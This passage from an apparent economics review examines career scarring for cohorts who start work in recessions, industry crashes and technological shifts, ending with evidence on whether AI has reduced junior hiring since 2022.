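That assumption makes less sense for a class that graduated in a slump. Many capable people miss out on regular jobs in a bad year, so those without one should be a stronger group than usual, and employers could take this into account. Genda and colleagues argue that the stigma survives because assessing applicants is expensive and temporary jobs reveal little about ability. An employer can't tell someone who narrowly missed a regular job from the weakest applicant without paying to assess them. Even the least desirable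 regular job shows that some employer chose that person over others, so it can be safer to hire someone who got such a job in a good year than a possibly better applicant who got none in a bad year.

If this is right, less educated people should lose most, because they are the most likely to miss out on regular jobs. Comparing regions, Genda and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of unemployment at entry lowered the annual earnings of Japanese men without a college education by 5 to 7 percent for twelve years. For college-educated men, the loss started at 4.6 percent and fell to 2.3 percent. American men without a college education had only a temporary loss. When the researchers accounted for the share of each class with regular jobs, the loss for less educated Japanese men shrank by about three percentage points in the first six years. The effect was also larger for low earners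 than for high earners.

The contrast with the United States may be smaller than it looks. Unemployment varies much less in Japan, so an extra percentage point is a bigger shock there. Also, when Genda and colleagues added people who had graduated as early as 1976, their estimate of the loss for less educated Americans became larger and longer-lasting, closer to what Schwandt and von Wachter found.

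It is also unclear whether the first job itself does the damage. Teruyama and Toda (2017) found in *Polarization and Persistence in the Japanese Labor Market* that when Japanese workers change jobs, their chances of getting a regular job depend more on their previous job than on their first. That suggests people get stuck because one temporary job leads to another, and that a regular job at any point would undo much of the harm.

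### What has to recover

After most recessions, employers eventually start hiring juniors again. Whether an unlucky class could catch up without that recovery in hiring depends on what is holding it back.

If the problem is a worse first employer, graduates can recover only if better firms start hiring again, though not necessarily juniors. A graduate who has found some relevant work can move up as long as those firms still want people with a few years' experience, but someone who never got started can't. Hiring also has to recover soon enough, because a vacancy that appears eight years later is less useful to someone who has bought a house and has children at school. Moving to another region helps only if demand is stronger there, which might not be true if AI reduced junior hiring in every region at once.

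People can make up missing skills without a recovery in junior hiring. The bookkeeper needs someone to give her a job as an auditor, and then time to learn the work. But if firms recruit auditors only from their own trainees and have stopped taking trainees, she can't get that job. People on a low salary scale or contract depend even less on junior vacancies. They need other employers to compete for workers like them.

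Where employers prefer new graduates, a recovery in junior hiring may not help those who missed out a few years earlier, because the vacancies go to the next class. Forsythe described this among American law firms after the Great Recession. This preference is also the mechanism most likely to concentrate losses on a few classes, since a rebound widens the gap between the unlucky class and the one after it.

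In the mid-2000s, some Japanese employers began opening jobs meant for new graduates to people one to three years out of school. Kondo (2023), in *Scars of the Job Market "Ice-Age"*, examined whether scarring had since weakened. The ice age was the long slump that hit the classes of 1993 to 2004. Among men who had left high school between 1984 and 2004, each extra percentage point of regional unemployment at entry lowered annual income by about 9 percent in the first three years and by about 4 percent after ten years. For the classes of 1993 to 2013, the early loss was under 3 percent and not statistically different from zero. College graduates were still less likely to have a regular job in their first three years if unemployment had been high.

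But the classes of 2005 to 2009, who graduated as unemployment was falling, were mostly no better off than those who graduated at the bottom of the slump. The main exception was full-time employees, especially those with only a high school education, whose pay partly recovered. Kondo thinks scarring may have weakened because young people were changing jobs more often and employers had opened up their graduate recruitment, though she can't confirm either explanation. She also warns that her estimates are imprecise and that better data might still show scarring. Like other comparisons between regions, hers would miss a loss shared by every region and every later class.

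## What happened to graduates whose chosen industry collapsed as they left university?

Many of these graduates never worked in the industry they had trained for, but that didn't always leave them much poorer. Relative to graduates in other subjects, Swedish computing graduates who entered work after the technology crash of 2000 started with earnings about 24 percent lower than those who had entered during the boom. After ten years the gap was about 6 percent. MBAs who missed out on Wall Street jobs lost far more, because no other career paid nearly as well.

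In a recession, most employers cut hiring at the same time. When a single industry collapses, other employers still have vacancies, so a graduate's loss depends on how much those employers value her training.

### Missing Wall Street

*The Making of an Investment Banker* (Oyer, 2008) used job histories from a survey of Stanford MBAs in the classes of 1960 to 1995, counting money management and venture capital as investment banking. Banks hire more when the stock market is rising, and the swing in hiring was largest around the crash of October 1987. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Are Wall Street Careers Just the Luck of the Draw?*, 26 percent of those who graduated two years before the crash became investment bankers, compared with 17 percent of those who graduated two years after it.

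People who start in banking might stay because they like it or are good at it, so to isolate the effect of the first job, Oyer used market conditions during each class's studies as an instrument. Students can't easily predict these conditions when they enroll, and they seem unlikely to affect someone's career ten years later except through the first job.

Using merger activity, trading volume and volatility, he estimated that starting in banking made a graduate about 74 percentage points more likely to work there in any later year. The effect was still present 19 years after graduation. When he used only the stock market's return, the estimate was 28 points and the true effect could be zero, though the estimate was much larger for people who had worked in finance before their MBA.

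Wall Street was booming again by the early 1990s, but the share of the post-crash classes working there stayed low for as long as Oyer could follow them. He found that people who started in banking were more likely to be there later, by almost exactly the same margin in good years and bad. If some people would choose banking whatever it paid and others only when it paid unusually well, those who joined in booms should have left sooner than those who joined in slumps.

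Students in boom years also seem to have been well prepared. They took more finance courses, and finance enrollments dropped sharply after the crash. Oyer concluded that many Stanford MBAs could have become bankers, and that those who became bankers gained something early on that kept them in banking. He couldn't tell whether it was skill, contacts or getting used to the money.

Oyer estimated that a person who graduated in a rising market and started in banking would earn $1.5 million to $5 million more, in present value, than the same person would have earned after graduating in a falling market and starting elsewhere. The range is wide because the estimate depends on the alternative career, the discount rate and whether the comparison covers ten years or twenty.

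The market changed the first job of only a few people in each class. Oyer estimates that about 50 more graduates went to Wall Street from the classes of 1986 and 1987 than from the next two classes, which gave the earlier two classes an extra $75 million to $250 million over twenty years. That averages $107,000 to $357,000 each across about 700 people, but in his calculation the 50 received all of it.

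These estimates assume that someone who gets into banking only because the market is strong earns as much as the average banker. Oyer also tried removing the best-paid 30 percent of bankers, on the theory that they would have got in in any market. The premium over consulting then disappeared, and the premium over most other careers fell to between $666,000 and $1.7 million. But many people probably left bonuses out of their reported salaries, which would make the true gap larger.

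The loss in wellbeing was probably smaller than the loss in pay. Oyer thinks much of the extra pay in banking makes up for long hours, travel and risk. In one of his calculations, a 77-hour week at a bank would leave someone no better off than a 40-hour week in an ordinary job.

### Economists who graduated in a thin year

Academic economists get even fewer second chances. Oyer (2006), in *The Macro-Foundations of Microeconomics*, followed 2,393 people who looked for work after doctorates at seven American universities between 1979 and 2004. He measured demand by the number of academic jobs advertised each year. When advertised jobs rose by a tenth of their 1980 level, a new economist's chance of a tenure-track job (one that can become permanent) at a top-50 university rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of about 30 percent.

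Starting in a top-50 job made an economist about 60 percentage points more likely to hold one in a given later year, though the effect weakened somewhat over time. Few economists moved up later. In a typical year, only 1 or 2 percent of those in top-50 jobs had moved into one since the year before.

Oyer had no pay data, so he counted publications. Economists who got better first jobs because they graduated in a good year seem to have published more over the next ten years. In his example, starting at Boston University rather than the somewhat lower-ranked Washington University in St. Louis meant roughly one more paper over a decade for someone who would publish 10 to 15.

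The estimate is imprecise, but it bears on why the effect lasts. If the effect lasted only because later employers underrated economists with modest first jobs, the unlucky economists would be just as productive as the lucky ones. Oyer's result suggests that the first job changes what people can do, which fits Gibbons and Waldman's idea of task-specific skills. Employers may also hold a weak start against people.

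### The technology crash

The Nasdaq index, which includes many American technology companies, fell from 5,132 in March 2000 to 1,108 in October 2002 (Stanford, *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*). Swedish technology firms went through a similar collapse, and *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off* (Liu, 2024) followed the people who had just trained to work for them.

Liu compared graduates in computing and electronics with graduates in other subjects from the same college and year who had gone to the same high school and had similar grades there at about 15. Most Swedish students choose their subject before they start college, so the classes that graduated into the crash had mostly chosen theirs before it happened. About 60 percent of the computing graduates of 2000 worked in the IT industry, compared with about 20 percent of the class of 2003.

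At first, the boom classes earned much more than other graduates and the crash classes earned less. The crash classes earned about 24 percent less than the boom classes (27 log points), but part of that gap reflects the boom classes' good luck. Liu left out people who earned very little in a given year, so the early loss doesn't fully count those who found no work.

Ten years later, the crash classes were still 15 percentage points less likely to work in the IT industry. Most of those outside it had caught up by moving into other well-paid occupations rather than computing jobs at other kinds of company. The MBAs also found work elsewhere, but the jobs they had missed paid several times as much as most alternatives.

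Established workers lost pay too. Swedish computing graduates who had started work before the boom lost about 16 log points relative to other graduates between the boom and the crash. They mostly stayed in the industry and moved to firms that paid less.

Joining the industry at the height of the boom also had a downside. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, used French payroll records to follow managers and professionals who took their first full-time job by age 30. The share of these newcomers who started in information and communication technology rose from 17 to 31 percent during the boom, then fell back to 19 percent. Few older workers moved into the industry.

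People who joined the industry between 1998 and 2001 started on about 5 percent more than similar people who started elsewhere in the same years. By 2015 they earned 6 percent less. Over fifteen years they were about €18,000 worse off, or 4 percent of their earnings. Hombert and Matray worked out why by looking at people who had joined the industry just before and after them.

| Started work | Pay at the start, compared with other industries | Pay by 2015, compared with other industries |
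|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | Similar or slightly higher | About 6% lower |
| 1998–2001 | About 5% higher | About 6% lower |
| 2003–05 | Slightly lower | No gap |

The boom attracting weaker candidates does not seem to explain the losses, because the people who joined in 1994 to 1996 made their choice before it began and fell behind just as far. Low pay across the industry after the crash does not seem to explain them either, because the people who joined in 2003 to 2005 did not fall behind.

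Hombert and Matray's explanation is that the skills people learned during the boom quickly went out of date. Only those in technical jobs fell behind, and they fell further behind if they had started at firms with a larger share of technical staff. Layoffs don't explain the relative decline, because almost all of it happened while people stayed in the same job. A newer version of the paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), reaches the same conclusion and adds that investors had put a disproportionate share of their money into the firms whose workers' productivity later fell most.

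The French and Swedish studies group people differently, which may explain why the French result for 2003 to 2005 seems to conflict with the large early losses in Sweden. Hombert and Matray group people by the industry of their first job, so a French computing graduate who had to start in another industry after the crash is in the comparison group. Liu groups people by degree, and so counts the equivalent Swede as hit by the crash. The French data therefore show that people who got into the industry after the crash did fine, but not what happened to those who couldn't get in.

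Researchers disagree about whether technical skills generally go out of date faster than others. David Deming and Kadeem Noray compared graduates of different ages and found that the pay advantage of computer science and engineering degrees shrinks over a career. *College Majors and Earnings Growth* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper that follows the same people over time, finds that computer science and engineering graduates' earnings grow at least as fast as other graduates'. This is compatible with the French finding, which concerns particular classes during a burst of rapid change, but it makes it riskier to assume that every class of technical graduates will suffer the same way.

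### Which degrees cushion a bad start

In an ordinary recession, a high-paying subject offers graduates some protection, though it offered less in the Great Recession. Altonji and colleagues also found that people who studied those subjects were slightly less likely to go on to an advanced degree if they graduated into a recession, perhaps because studying longer would have meant giving up more pay.

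An industry bust can reverse the usual pattern, in which graduates in better-paid subjects lose less. Computing was among the best-paid subjects in Sweden, and its graduates were hit hardest because most of them had been heading for the same industry. Liu points out that highly specialized graduates therefore face a risk that studies of recessions don't measure. A degree that leads to several industries should protect better against this kind of shock than one that leads to the highest starting salary, though neither study tests that directly.

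The Swedish graduates recovered faster than people who graduate into general recessions usually do. Liu takes this as a sign that they quickly learned a broader set of skills. Employers in other industries were still hiring, which probably helped.

### Students who follow today's salaries

A degree takes about four years, so students who choose a subject because it pays well now will graduate into a different market. Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) models this. High pay attracts a large class, which pushes down starting pay when it graduates. Low pay then puts off new students, and the small class that follows starts on higher pay.

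In an invented example, starting pay in a normal year is $90,000 minus $1,000 for every thousand new engineers. Students look only at current pay, and 500 choose engineering for every $1,000 of it. A salary of $60,000 attracts 30,000 students, who also earn $60,000 when they graduate, so pay and class size stay the same from one class to the next. Then a boom raises starting pay by $30,000 but ends before the students it attracted have graduated.

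| Year of graduation | Demand | New engineers | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Boom | 30,000 | $90,000 |
| 4 | Normal | 45,000 | $45,000 |
| 8 | Normal | 22,500 | $67,500 |
| 12 | Normal | 33,750 | $56,250 |
| 16 | Normal | 28,125 | $61,875 |

Starting pay for the class of year 4 is 25 percent below normal. Employers want as many engineers as they did before the boom, so the whole loss comes from the size of the class. Four years later, a class half as large starts on pay 12.5 percent above normal. If demand had also fallen below normal in year 4, as it did after the technology crash, that year's class would have done even worse.

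The swings in this example halve each time because a $1,000 change in pay moves 500 students. If it moved more than 1,000 students, each swing would be larger than the last.

Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen objected in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) that students think about their whole careers and try to anticipate demand. If students knew the boom was about to end, the usual 30,000 would enroll, and the class of year 4 would earn $60,000. Using several decades of American data, Ryoo and Rosen concluded that engineering enrollment closely followed career prospects and that students looked ahead to some extent.

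In both models, a class is exposed to a shock that nobody saw coming. Someone who enrolled in 1998 and graduated in 2002 couldn't have planned for the crash. The models differ more about how soon students return to the subject. Students who look ahead should return as soon as its prospects improve, whereas those who follow current pay will stay away for longer.

American students avoided computer science for years after the dot-com crash. According to Stanford, the number of bachelor's degrees in the subject rose by an average of 15 percent a year from 1997 to 2003, so classes kept growing for three years after the Nasdaq peaked. The number then fell for several years. Employers were hiring at their pre-crash rate again by 2004, and by 2005 computing graduates had better job prospects than graduates in other subjects, but student numbers didn't rise substantially until after 2007. Stanford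 attributes the delay partly to memories of the crash and partly to widespread fear that employers would automate computing jobs or move them abroad.

Pay may be a simpler explanation. According to the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018), computer scientists' earnings fell relative to those of other college graduates until 2006. Enrollment began to recover soon afterwards, roughly as Freeman's model would predict. The figures cover computer scientists of all ages, so they are only a rough guide to new graduates' pay.

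Universities were slow to adjust as well. During the boom, technology companies were hiring the people who would otherwise have taught computer science, and in 1997–98 departments filled only about half of their open tenure-track positions. According to Stanford, departments would probably have had to restrict enrollment if the industry hadn't collapsed first.

In *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments*, Russell Weinstein found that universities in areas more exposed to the technology crash had larger changes in the number of students choosing related subjects. This is another sign that students don't plan as carefully as Ryoo and Rosen's model suggests. Computing graduates can move to wherever the jobs are, so students weighing their long-term prospects would have had less reason to react to nearby layoffs.

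## When earlier technologies removed entry-level jobs, did newcomers or established workers bear the loss?

Sometimes established workers bore the loss, and sometimes newcomers did. When American telephone companies introduced direct dialing in the 1920s and 1930s, established operators lost out, while the young women who came after them found other work at about the same rate as before. When robots spread through German manufacturing, established workers became more likely to stay at their plants, and factories took on fewer young people. Computing jobs returned after the technology crash, but these entry-level operator and factory jobs did not, so newcomers depended on demand from other employers.

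### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Turnover was so high that about 14 percent of those born around 1900 did the job at some point. It paid better than factory work, and companies looked for a pleasing voice, quick arithmetic and a steady temper. By the early 1920s AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators.

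A telephone operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of subscribers, so big networks needed more and more operators. In the late 1910s, AT&T's local companies began installing mechanical switches and telephones with dials. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes and eliminated most local operator jobs at once.

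Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these changeovers from AT&T's archives and some 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, which usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, but chance played a part. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939.

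Because dialing arrived in different years, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities much as recession studies compare states:

Y = β·Post + ζ + η + φX + ε

Y might be the share of 18-year-old women in a city who have a job in a given census year. Post is 1 if the city has switched and 0 if it hasn't. The ζ and η terms correspond to the state and year terms in the recession equation, and X lets the trend vary with city size. In an invented example, 4 percent of young women in both Lawrence and Lowell are operators in 1920, and only Lawrence switches by 1930. The share that year is 1 percent in Lawrence and 4.5 percent in Lowell. It fell by 3 points in Lawrence and rose by 0.5 in Lowell, so β is −3.5 points.

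The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched, and it never recovered. Operators as a share of all young women in the city, employed or not, fell by 0.66 percentage points. The share of young women with a job would have fallen by the same amount if none of those who would have become operators had found other work, but it rose by 0.03 points. Young women were no more likely to be married or in school.

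That estimate could be off by about 0.85 points in either direction, so we can't quite rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, that nobody found a replacement job. Full replacement is more believable because other occupations grew by about enough to offset the lost jobs. The figures below show the change, in percentage points, in each occupation's share of working young women after a city switched.

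| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlor worker | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Typists earned about as much as telephone operators, and restaurant workers earned less. Women in their early twenties therefore ended up in occupations with roughly the same pay, while teenagers ended up in occupations that typically paid about 2 percent less than they would otherwise have had. The census didn't ask about wages until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of lower pay in cities that had just switched to dial service, but their estimates can't rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

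Feigenbaum and Gross then looked for what had created the new jobs. Savings on calls can't explain them, since telephone companies usually raised their rates after a changeover, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The newcomers didn't push other groups out of typing or restaurant work either. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from local industries that had never employed a secretary before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that such employers may have already wanted these workers but faced too much competition for them from the telephone company.

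### What happened to the operators themselves

Most women changed their surnames when they married, so they are hard to follow from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists built on the website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They matched most of the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighborhood. They could then check whether operators fell behind these neighbors only in cities that switched.

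Ten years later, a woman whose city had switched was about 8 percentage points less likely to be an operator, and only a few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. She was also about 4 points less likely to be working at all, or 7 points if she had been over 25 at the start. Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the occupations of former operators elsewhere. That gap was at least as large for women who had been teenagers, so younger women who already had the job weren't spared. A government survey at the time found that 51 of 78 displaced operators had work again a year later, many after a period of unemployment and at lower pay.

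The contrast with later classes is striking, but the evidence on those classes comes from a census taken every ten years. It could easily miss a temporary setback among women who left school in the year of the changeover. Feigenbaum and Gross did find that employment held up among women aged 26 to 35, which counts against a lasting loss of work.

Few operators made a career of the job, and as many as 40 percent left each year. A young woman who became a typist instead usually missed only a few years of operator work at similar pay. A graduate who can't get a trainee post at a law firm misses the usual way of becoming a lawyer, so the young women who would have become operators may have had an easier time than graduates would if their entry-level jobs disappeared.

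### Robots in German factories

Even where operator jobs survived, newcomers rarely got them, because companies still needed operators mainly for long-distance and emergency calls, which required experience. The share of the industry's operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from 59 percent in 1930 to 28 percent in 1940. Much later, German manufacturers also cut back on new workers more than on existing ones.

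*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compares 402 local areas between 1994 and 2014, using social security records for almost all private-sector employees. No one had counted the robots in each area, so the paper predicts the increase from the local mix of industries. It multiplies each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots that industry added per thousand workers nationwide, then adds up the results. Carmakers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers, so an area with a tenth of its jobs in car making would gain more than 10 per thousand from that industry alone. The average predicted increase was 4.6 per thousand.

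German industries might have bought robots because they were booming, which would make the boom's effects look like effects of the robots. The economists therefore used robot purchases in seven other European countries as an instrument for the German increase.

Over the twenty years, each extra robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.47 percent and raised employment in other sectors by about 0.72 percent. That is roughly 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2 more jobs elsewhere per robot, so total employment barely changed. The table breaks down each change by where people were in 1994, as a percentage of the sector's employment that year.

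| Position in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| In the sector, and still at the same plant in 2014 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| In the sector, but at a different plant by 2014 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labor market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| Working in the other sector | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Working in another area | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Not employed | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

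People who had not started work by 1994 account for more than half of the fall in manufacturing jobs. Established factory workers account for only about a sixth, because an increase in the number who stayed at their plant offset much of the decrease in the number who moved to another one. About three quarters of the increase in staying came from workers who changed occupation within the plant, usually to one with less routine work and higher typical pay.

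The estimates for newcomers are less certain than the table suggests. Dauth and colleagues calculated two sets of standard errors, and with the more cautious set neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They also put everyone who started work between 1995 and 2014 in a single group, which could hide large differences between classes, so we can't tell from the German evidence whether a few classes bore most of the loss.

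The study also provides little evidence on how well newcomers did afterwards. They started in services instead of factories, so none of them lost a factory job, and the economists tracked individual earnings only for people already working in 1994. In areas with more robots, a growing share of workers under 30 had university degrees and a shrinking share had apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think the young might even have gained in the long run, but they can't establish this from their data.

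It is also unclear how well established workers did. In *German Robots*, an earlier version of the research, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues attributed the entire fall in manufacturing employment to fewer new jobs for young people, and concluded that established workers had kept their jobs but for lower wages. In the 2021 version, average earnings hardly changed. Workers whose plants kept them earned more than they otherwise would have, while those who had to leave their plant or the industry earned considerably less and didn't easily recover.

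### Losing a job to technology

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, describes an April 2026 research note by Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels of Goldman Sachs on American workers in that last position. They identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980, then used long-running federal surveys to follow more than 20,000 people, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s.

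In the ten years after losing their jobs, workers displaced by technology saw their real earnings grow nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people who had lost jobs in other occupations. They took about a month longer to find work than others who had lost a job, and tended to end up in more routine roles. Their pay initially fell by over 3 percent, while KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported a negligible drop for other job losers.

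Losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers. Mei and Rindels say this is because these workers were more willing to change occupations and move into more analytical work, and conclude that past experience contradicts fears for new graduates. But even the young had some lasting losses. People who lost a job between 25 and 35 bought homes later, built up less wealth and were less likely to be married at a given age.

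The Goldman study follows people who lost a job, so it can't show what happens to someone who never got a first one. A displaced 28-year-old has several years' experience to offer, whereas Forsythe found that firms pass over new entrants when applicants are plentiful. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move into analytical work, but that may be harder now because current AI can do much of the drafting, research and coding that junior analysts do.

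Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, find that earnings fall more after a job loss in occupations that technology has changed more. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss. They measured how much each occupation had changed from the skill requirements in almost all American online job advertisements.

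Suppose an architectural drafter who has always worked on paper loses her job after most firms have switched to design software. Drafting jobs are still open, but they require software she has never used. If she can't learn it quickly, she has to take a lower-paid job that her existing skills qualify her for, perhaps in an office. In a question-and-answer piece about the research, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, the economists confirm that the results come from people leaving the occupations that technology had changed most.

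If the drafter had kept her job, her employer might have taught her the software, as German plants moved workers to new tasks. A student who learned it in college could apply for the vacancies she can't fill. A student who learned only to draw on paper couldn't fill them either, and would also lack her experience.

### When the new work needs new skills

Technology also increases demand for some kinds of worker, and perhaps only the young can meet it. In the United States, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900 with the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980. They scored each occupation by how heavily the industries that employed it used the new technology, then tracked men's employment for about forty years.

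After 1900, employment in the occupations that benefited grew quickly, and manufacturing pay rose little relative to pay in other work. Men over 30 moved into these occupations almost as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21 percent larger. After 1980, pay in the occupations that benefited rose within a decade, but employment there didn't grow faster than in other occupations until after 2000. Nearly all of that growth came from younger men, whose response was 124 percent larger than older men's. Employment in computer-intensive occupations also grew faster among the young than the old in all 17 developed countries studied.

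They explain the difference by how far the skills in demand were from those that people already had. To measure this, they divided each occupation into manual, routine and cognitive tasks and calculated the distance between any two occupations:

D = Σ x log(x/x′)

Here x is the share of a task in one occupation and x′ is its share in the other. If two occupations have the same task mix, the distance is zero. If one is 60 percent cognitive, 20 percent routine and 20 percent manual, and the other has the cognitive and manual shares swapped, the distance is 0.44. The occupations that gained from computers were unusually far from the rest of the economy, unlike those that gained from factory technology after 1900. This comparison uses modern task measures for both periods because comprehensive data on tasks in 1900 don't exist.

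The model has two kinds of work and a series of generations. Each generation chooses its skills before it starts work, and can change jobs later only as far as those skills allow. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 workers do the new kind of work, and an innovation leads employers to want 40 at the current relative wage. Every 1 percent rise in that wage reduces the number they want by one.

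If established workers can't switch, only 20 people are available, so pay in the new work rises by 20 percent. If ten established workers can switch, pay rises by only 10 percent. Young people therefore have more reason to train for the new work when older workers can't do it. As they start work and older people retire, the number of workers in the new work rises and the extra pay shrinks. The economy adjusts only as fast as one generation replaces another, and the classes that train first gain the most.

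Adão and colleagues could reproduce the period after 1980 with the model by assuming that established workers couldn't switch at all, and the period after 1900 by letting them switch more easily. Slow adjustment reduces the overall benefit because the gains take longer to arrive, and they go mostly to future generations.

The model may understate the risk to young people because it assumes every generation knows how pay will develop before choosing its skills. In Freeman's cobweb model, students look only at current salaries and can all train for the same work at once. Students halfway through a degree when demand changes are also closer to the first model's established workers than to its newcomers, and they may not have jobs to fall back on.

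### What separates the cases

Newcomers can avoid the loss only if other employers are hiring when the entry-level jobs disappear. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe at its start, young women's employment fell after the switch to dial telephones, and it fell more where the local slump was deeper. It also fell in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men and offered fewer office jobs.

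The Goldman economists also found that recessions widened the gap between workers who had lost jobs to technology and other job losers. The difference in time unemployed grew by about three weeks, and the differences in the risk of losing work again and of leaving the labor force each grew by five percentage points. Germany's service sector grew enough to replace the factory jobs, but this isn't guaranteed even in a rich country. Dauth and colleagues took their method from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had found that robots reduced both employment and wages in the United States.

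Who loses also depends on whether a firm has other work for its existing employees. Telephone companies had little else to offer their operators, so both the operators and people hoping to become operators lost out. German plants could move machine operators to other tasks and hire fewer new workers instead. An employer that uses AI for first drafts and has experienced staff check them is more like the German plants, so it is more likely to cut junior hiring than to dismiss established staff.

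Estimates from Dauth and colleagues don't support the idea that protecting established workers shifted the loss to the young. The increase in established workers staying at their plants was twice as large in areas with strong unions as in areas with weak ones, yet the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs for newcomers was smaller where unions were strong. For each extra robot per thousand workers, that loss was 0.13 percent of manufacturing employment in those areas, compared with 0.42 percent elsewhere. These estimates are imprecise, and the areas may have differed in other ways.

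Finally, newcomers need time to prepare for whatever work is growing. Someone who might have become a telephone operator could wait tables immediately, or learn to type in much less time than a degree takes. Young Germans had two decades to choose universities over apprenticeships. A student who has spent three years preparing for one profession has to find work that uses the same training or pay for more education.

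## Have the classes that graduated since 2022 been hurt, and was AI the cause?

These classes have had a harder start than those of the late 2010s, but it is too early to know whether the harm will last, since the class of 2023 graduated only a little over three years ago. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in the occupations where it can do the most, and the evidence is stronger from 2024 on than for 2023. But some of the trouble began before ChatGPT, and economists disagree about how much of the rest AI caused.

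### A bad market for graduates in particular

The usual source for graduates' unemployment is a Federal Reserve Bank of New York series that goes back to 1990 and covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026 (New York Fed, 2026). In June it was 5.7 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for all workers. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reported that the graduates' rate then fell to 5.2 percent in the third quarter, its lowest level in more than a year.

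A two-point rise in unemployment is small compared with the rise of about five points in a severe recession, but it is unusual because it happened while other workers were doing fairly well. For most of the period since 1990, recent graduates were less likely to be unemployed than the average worker. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) showed that they lost that advantage in early 2019, and that by June 2026 their unemployment rate was above the average by the widest margin on record.

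More graduates are also working in occupations that don't usually require a degree. The New York Fed calls these graduates underemployed, and they made up 42.5 percent of those with jobs in the third quarter of 2026. Some of their jobs pay well, and some lead to better ones.

Part of the lost advantage comes from how the unemployment rate works. It counts only people who are looking for a job, so a group's rate can fall because its members have given up. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* calls the exclusive focus on this rate the biggest weakness in the case against AI. Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* finds that labor force participation fell by 2.6 percentage points among young people without degrees between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points among young graduates. Comparing the two groups' unemployment rates therefore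 makes graduates look worse off than they are.

### Missing junior jobs

The most influential evidence that AI was the cause comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; updated August 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The researchers follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare the two most exposed groups with the other three.

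Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent. In the other three it grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have gone from 100 young workers to 110, but they went to 89:

shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 19 percent

The same calculation a year earlier gave 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent.

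The 19 percent is a gap between two kinds of job, and the share of young people who lost out is smaller. When a graduate takes a job in a hospital kitchen instead of a software firm, the exposed group shrinks and the other group grows, so the gap widens from both sides. The exposed occupations employed 57 percent of these young workers at the start. Their decline removed about six jobs for every hundred young workers, and growth in other occupations replaced about four, much as other work absorbed the young women who would have become telephone operators. But total employment at ages 22 to 25 still ended 2 percent lower, while employment in every older group grew.

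The gap comes from slower hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as elsewhere. As in an ordinary recession, the loss fell on people who hadn't yet been hired.

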